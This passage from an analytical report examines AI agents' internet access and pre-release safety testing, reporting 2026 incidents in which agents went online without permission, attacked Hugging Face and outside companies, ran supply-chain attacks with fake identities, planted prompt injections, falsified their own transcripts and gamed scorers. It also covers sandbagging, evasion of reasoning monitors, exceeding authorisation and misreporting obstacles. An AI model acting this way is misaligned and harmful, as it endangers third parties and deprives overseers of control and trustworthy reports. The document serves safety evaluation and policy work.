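A researcher whom the WebGPT team had consulted answered the critic and went further than Hilton, preferring weaker models with more access over stronger models kept in isolation. The researcher argued that a model clever enough to be dangerous online would very likely be dangerous offline too, and that relying on isolation makes a single leak catastrophic. If a successor to WebGPT cheated at its task, the researcher added, people would learn a great deal from it with almost no harm.

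The charge of setting a precedent is hard to assess. As one commenter pointed out, Facebook's researchers had published a language model that used a search engine about six months earlier, though it only received documents and could not follow links. Companies also had obvious commercial reasons to build browsing assistants. A more practical weakness is that Nakano and colleagues did not say how capable a model must be before the decision changes, or what would count as proof. Their rule depends on someone remembering to reconsider the decision for each new model.

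### What a connection adds to a model's abilities

To measure how much access to the internet or tools helps a model, testers would run it on the same tasks with and without that access, using the same computing budget. Any difference in the results would then come from the access.

Comparing WebGPT with GPT-3 gives some evidence of the effect of internet access, though on a harmless subject. Nakano and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3, with a prompt intended to make it more truthful, answered "I have no comment" to 49% of them. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and was still more truthful overall, although it sometimes quoted highly unreliable websites. But OpenAI had also trained WebGPT on human demonstrations and ratings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the browser alone.

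Comparisons on dangerous tasks are also difficult because the answers may be online. In ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI uses, a model must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before July 2026. When agents working on the test got online without permission, some read the test's published code and worked out how to calculate flags without exploiting anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had a method for every task they were given within hours.

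OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted those flags, so comparing scores would have shown a huge benefit from internet access on these tasks, even though the agents' skill at exploiting software had not changed. Testers can avoid this error by checking how the model obtained each answer, but that is much more work than checking the answer.

METR says that by working together, the agents also reached milestones that none could have reached alone. However, they had gained internet access and a way to exchange messages at the same time, so we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed.

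The studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more readily than chatbots measure willingness. They provide little evidence about how much tools improve a model's ability to do the work. The benefit probably varies a lot between tasks. For example, a model that knows how to carry out an attack but lacks a particular program benefits greatly from being able to download it, while tools may not help a model that doesn't understand the target.

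### AISI's test with a live connection

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, one established and one new, and deliberately gave them live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have a connection, and that the models needed one to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. The test had no offline group, so the results do not show how much the connection improved the models' performance.

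On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. A review found that agents had taken 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, beginning on 25 July:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
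| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages and files designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. It planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might read them, which made the model the attacker in a prompt injection. One badly behaved agent can therefore endanger other people's agents.

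Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate under these conditions would be 10% to 36%. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 17 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The test therefore shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, but this does not rule out the same behavior, since the true rate across the group could still be as high as about 8%.

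AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training clearly needed such instructions.

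In a passage of its technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI calls it "uncertain" whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. If it thought it was deceiving fictional people, its intentions would be less worrying, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code.

The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several failed only narrowly, because people were alert rather than because a technical barrier stopped them. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nakano and colleagues had called for such a review in 2021. AISI also had a recent warning, since OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the agents' first unsanctioned action.

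AISI published its findings on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second tester disclosed further cases the same day. Across the two testers' cases, OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

### Models that should have been offline

AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month did not. OpenAI was running them in an internal evaluation on ExploitGym and intended them to work separately and offline, but they got around both restrictions. An internal research model, running with fewer safeguards than a public product, was mainly responsible for the break-in.

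OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted about 1,200 that used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and stole credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and later into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

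OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thinks they mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the days they spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

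Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI's explanation for this behaviour resembles the old Wikipedia example. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed hidden files, system settings and the limits of their tools to cheat, and training then reinforced the behaviour. The worry in 2021 was that a model would stumble on a harmful shortcut and learn to repeat it. This seems to have happened, though in a far more capable system.

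METR's investigation is a useful but limited check on OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, so many and so long that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version, but METR says the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were not wholly trustworthy either, because agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

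After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to find a flag hidden on a fictional network and were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

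| Model and number of runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered that this might be a real attack, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation |
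| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for the early part of each run, because a test of hacking skill instructs the model to attack, and such tests normally have realistic targets. The false assurance also gave the models a reason to treat everything they found as part of the test. Anthropic thinks telling Claude which systems were off limits would probably have kept it off the internet.

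The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. In two of its runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it also carried on in the other two. Anthropic itself criticises Mythos 5 for how far it went to publish its package, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number. The newest model behaved best, which may indicate progress, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may also be chance, since there were only three models and each faced a different situation.

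### What the tests imply for ordinary use

The incidents do not provide a rate for normal use, and they hardly provide one for tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about 0.004%, a difference of roughly 1,900 times. These rates are not directly comparable because AISI included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic reported only successful intrusions. Anthropic's total number of runs may also include many that never had a working connection.

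Both may also have missed cases. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's security team did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after one of them first got online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs.

An ordinary customer's agent works under very different conditions. Its user asks for a spreadsheet or a website rather than a break-in, and the developer's safeguards are on. AISI says that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested and that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. That is plausible for such blatant attacks, but it is the company's own judgement, and Anthropic's auto mode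 did not catch every dangerous command.

Other conditions in the tests are common in everyday work. Users often set tasks that turn out to be impossible, forget to say what is off limits and leave the agent unattended. Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the OpenAI incident. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents most involved had also used unusually large amounts of computing power for reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies as they went on.

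The same tendency has appeared in ordinary programming. OpenAI found that an agent in training, assigned to recreate a software package, instead exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. No one had asked the agent to attack anything, though it harmed nobody outside the company.

Even a very low rate of attacks could matter because people use agents so much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one session in ten million led to an attack on an outsider, and that people ran five million sessions a day. An attack would happen about every two days, but a developer who ran 100,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of seeing one. A clean record in testing would therefore not show that an agent is safe. This example leaves out prompt injection, which may be the more common danger for a connected agent.

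### What withholding a connection can achieve

All of these agents reached their victims over a network. A model without network access can still cause harm through people who act on its answers, as people stressed in the older debate about isolation, but it can't create a false identity and write to a software maintainer by itself. The incidents therefore support the case for withholding internet access from capable models, at least during tests of attack skill. AISI now says it will require testers to justify such access instead of allowing it by default.

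OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to withhold internet access, and their models got online anyway. A written rule or a sentence in the prompt is not enough to confirm that a machine is offline. Testers have to try every route out before the test begins and monitor the traffic while it runs. Anthropic says either check would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

Scale makes isolation harder. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, and a company runs 20,000 of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is

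1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

and one may be enough. At OpenAI, agents that found a way online told others how to do it, so the security of the whole experiment depended on its most successful escapee. Keeping agents from communicating is thus almost as important as keeping each of them offline.

The incidents also bear on Hilton's doubts about restriction, since he was not persuaded that developers should worry about a period when models can do serious damage but cannot escape from a sandbox. Anthropic's models did real damage with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox either. A working barrier would probably have stopped both sets of models, although they might have tried harder if they had met one. For models like these, withholding the connection offers considerable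 protection.

OpenAI's research model fits Hilton's argument better. It was allowed to do little more than install certain software packages, and it used that permission to gain access to the internet. With a model that capable, a partial restriction gives much less protection than it appears to.

Developers can choose a middle option between no connection and an open one by letting an agent read websites but not change them. The most harmful actions in these incidents required Mythos 5 to open accounts, send messages, upload files or publish software. A tool like WebGPT's, limited to searching and following links, would have blocked most of that if it worked as designed, while still letting the model look up documentation. Hilton drew a similar line at real-world side effects. Read-only access would suit a research assistant better than agents that book travel or maintain a website, whose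 jobs require changing things. For those, a developer could limit the agent to particular sites and require approval before it creates an account or contacts someone new.

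## Can tests before release show that a model is safe?

A developer that gives an agent read-only access, or lets it act on a few approved sites, has to judge how the agent will behave before any customer has used it. Capability thresholds, estimates of added harm, limits on combined permissions and release in steps all depend on similar judgements. A developer can avoid them only by refusing to connect or publish the model at all. Developers base these judgements mainly on tests, which can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

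### How tests miss dangers

A model may run out of computing budget in a test before it has shown what it can do. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. AISI has found that a cap on computing also changes how fast models appear to be improving. Even if testers spend as much as they can afford, an attacker who expects a large ransom may spend more.

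Testers also have to find the right tools and methods. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the team at first thought useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have missed a serious danger in a product already on sale.

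A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

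The signs of a test are hard to hide. In April 2026 AISI described running the assistant OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. A language model simulated the replies from the tools. Another model, shown the original work and the replay, mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original work, which came from several models.

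Tests can also miss unsafe behavior when a model refuses the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no cases. But two of the models often refused to do the research, so the testers had less chance to see whether they would sabotage it.

### How tests exaggerate dangers

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulated research company with automated protection on its machines and no planted route for the attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra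 succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

These results do not mean that the models could break into a real company every time. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into first. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

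AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A larger budget, better tools or human guidance might have improved the models' results. The test therefore overstates the danger in some ways and understates it in others, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, as it had in its live-internet test. A developer must therefore test the safeguards separately before it can estimate the risk of a hosted release.

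Some models get high scores by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study broke the rules of cyber tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. As with ExploitGym, a scorer that checks only the answer can count this as hacking skill. The cheating is still worrying because it shows that the model ignores instructions.

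In biology, a model that helps people write a protocol may not help them complete the laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, models did not significantly change how many people finished the work.

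Tests can also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models now succeed in every completed run, so the range can't show how much more capable the next model is unless AISI makes it harder.

### Whether a model stays within its authority

In 2026, decisions about releasing a model began to depend partly on whether it stayed within the limits of its task. OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards must deal with unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the company announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October.

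According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the company held off on releasing a new model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* cites reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

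Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence is useful when a program crashes or a web page fails to load, but it can also lead an agent to get around a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI's replayed tasks include examples from GPT-6 Astra. When a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat program. Another user asked it to add fake users to a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal method, it added them directly to the database. In both cases the model was trying to do what the user wanted, but it should have asked first.

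The model has to tell a technical fault from a refusal of permission, even when its instructions don't cover the case, so a developer can't solve the problem by making it generally more cautious or more persistent. People often write such instructions badly. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's live-internet test listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI meant everything outside the range to be off limits, but the agents could connect to many systems that appeared on neither list.

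This criterion covers harms that capability thresholds usually miss, such as the coding agent that wiped a database. It also matters more to the person using the agent than a hacking score does. But OpenAI has a lot of freedom in applying it. Jain called the bar for public release "extremely high" but gave no number in the reported statement.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting, so outsiders would need the results for all three models to judge whether the company had applied the same standard. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores are a sign of falling behind, since he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment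 to become harder.

### Why a rate of 29.2% is hard to turn into a limit

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would repeat the kind of attack seen in the summer's incidents. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so the attacks could not reach anyone. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

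Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which nobody had requested, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested fewer times, never did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Unlike the older models, it often asked for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

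A regulator might want to forbid the release of any model that does this in more than, say, 5% of runs. But a small change in the instructions can move a model from one side of that limit to the other. OpenAI had published these results from AISI's evaluation about three weeks before AISI reported the 29.2%:

| What the instructions said | Runs with an out-of-scope attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether internet access was allowed | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
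| More explicitly, that internet access was not allowed | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

The figure in the first row differs from AISI's later figure of 29.2% for the same model, presumably because the set-up or the scoring had changed. A regulator would have to hold both constant, and a developer could then train its model to pass that test.

The rate also depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. A model that tries to attack an outside project but lacks the skill to finish may look better behaved than it is. This may partly explain GPT-5.5's score of zero.

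Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fictional, the test overstates the danger. But AISI thinks the model might behave the same way outside a simulation, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had already mistaken a real attack for a simulated one.

OpenAI's replayed tasks rank the two newest models in the opposite order, with a monitor flagging severe misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. Even Astra's rate of 0.063% amounts to about 630 flags per million tasks. Both results can be right, because AISI put the models in a situation likely to prompt misbehaviour, whereas OpenAI sampled ordinary work.

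To predict harm from AISI's rate, a developer would also need to know how often such situations arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run five million agent sessions a day and that one in 100,000, or 50 a day, resembles AISI's scenario. At a rate of 29.2%, about 15 of those 50 would lead to an attack, but at 0.4% there would be one attack every five days. Safeguards would stop some of these attacks. The test is good evidence that Astra needs containment and monitoring, and it can help to compare models under identical conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the public would be harmed.

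### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

A model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem, is often how testers learn that it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this text has become less useful for monitoring. Astra tends to write less of it than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI also measured how well models could control their reasoning when told to follow an odd rule, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told not to think about the question at all. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer.

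When OpenAI told Astra to do badly in a test, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Nobody has shown that it does this without being told to. Still, the finding makes any low score weaker evidence, because testers can't be sure that a model failed for lack of ability.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. It infers that the model can evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the claim about hidden reasoning unjustified. Tests can miss this ability, as they can miss any other.

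Monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning do much better. In OpenAI's sabotage test, a sensitive monitor of this kind caught almost everything, though GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alarm that pages security staff in the company's working system. In some tests, Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

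### What outside evaluators need

A developer has an interest in favourable results, so outsiders need a way to check them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
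| AL2 | Also see some internal data and retrain the model on chosen examples | Substantial, such as test methods and the error rates of safety filters | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings and safety filters | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Evaluators who can retrain a model can find abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. With access to internal reports, they can see whether the developer got conflicting results or tested the model only with its safeguards on. More access can also correct exaggerated fears, because evaluators can repeat a surprising test and look for mistakes.

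Evaluators also need time. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and a year later Apollo had only three days with Astra. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model before then, so the evaluators will have tested a different version. Deep access also makes it easier to leak trade secrets or steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with the methods other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts and supervised work on site.

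In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. CBS News reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed external evaluation. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could follow a model through training and ask about tests left out of the published report. METR's review of Anthropic shows some of these benefits and how much redactions can limit them. Embedded evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions and to say when a redaction hides something important.

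### Proof of danger and arguments for safety

Even an evaluator with full access faces a basic asymmetry. One successful attack shows that a model can carry out that attack, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. If a model behaves well in *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

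which makes *p* about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one session in ten million, testers would need about 30 million clean runs. At $168 each, the cost of a typical run on Zero Energy, that would come to about $5 billion.

Those runs would still cover only the situations that testers had thought of. AISI built its simulation from known incidents, and it says that finding kinds of failure not seen in earlier models is an "urgent and open" problem. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card six days after release, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". CSIS recommends repeating evaluations after release for this reason.

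Supporters of safety cases reply that a developer doesn't have to prove a model harmless in every possible situation. AISI limits these structured arguments to a particular training or deployment context. It has published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyber attacks, and an example that argues from safeguards against misuse. OpenAI can't make the first argument about Astra's cyber abilities, so it has to rely on safeguards.

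Suppose that an agent attempts something dangerous in one session in 1,000, its sandbox fails to contain one attempt in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, harm follows in

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

of sessions. Testers can check each of these rates with far fewer runs than they would need to observe the final one directly. But if the attempts clever enough to escape the sandbox are also the ones that fool the monitor, the monitor adds nothing and the rate is one in 100,000. AISI warns that both sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve, so a developer would have to test the layers together.

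A safety case can be wrong, but it shows reviewers which assumptions to challenge. It also has to change when the deployment changes. For example, an argument that depends on a closed network no longer holds once the agent has internet access.

Open weights are the hardest case, because anyone who downloads a model can remove the sandbox, the monitor and the filters. The case for safety then has to rest mainly on what the model can't do, even after retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before publishing the larger model, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might and concluded that it still fell short of the High level for biology and cyber attack. This is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, though an attacker may later find a better retraining method. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training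 was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but not necessarily one that would survive retraining. If retraining makes a model dangerous, its developer may still be able to make a safety case for a hosted version, but would find it very hard to make one for a downloadable version.
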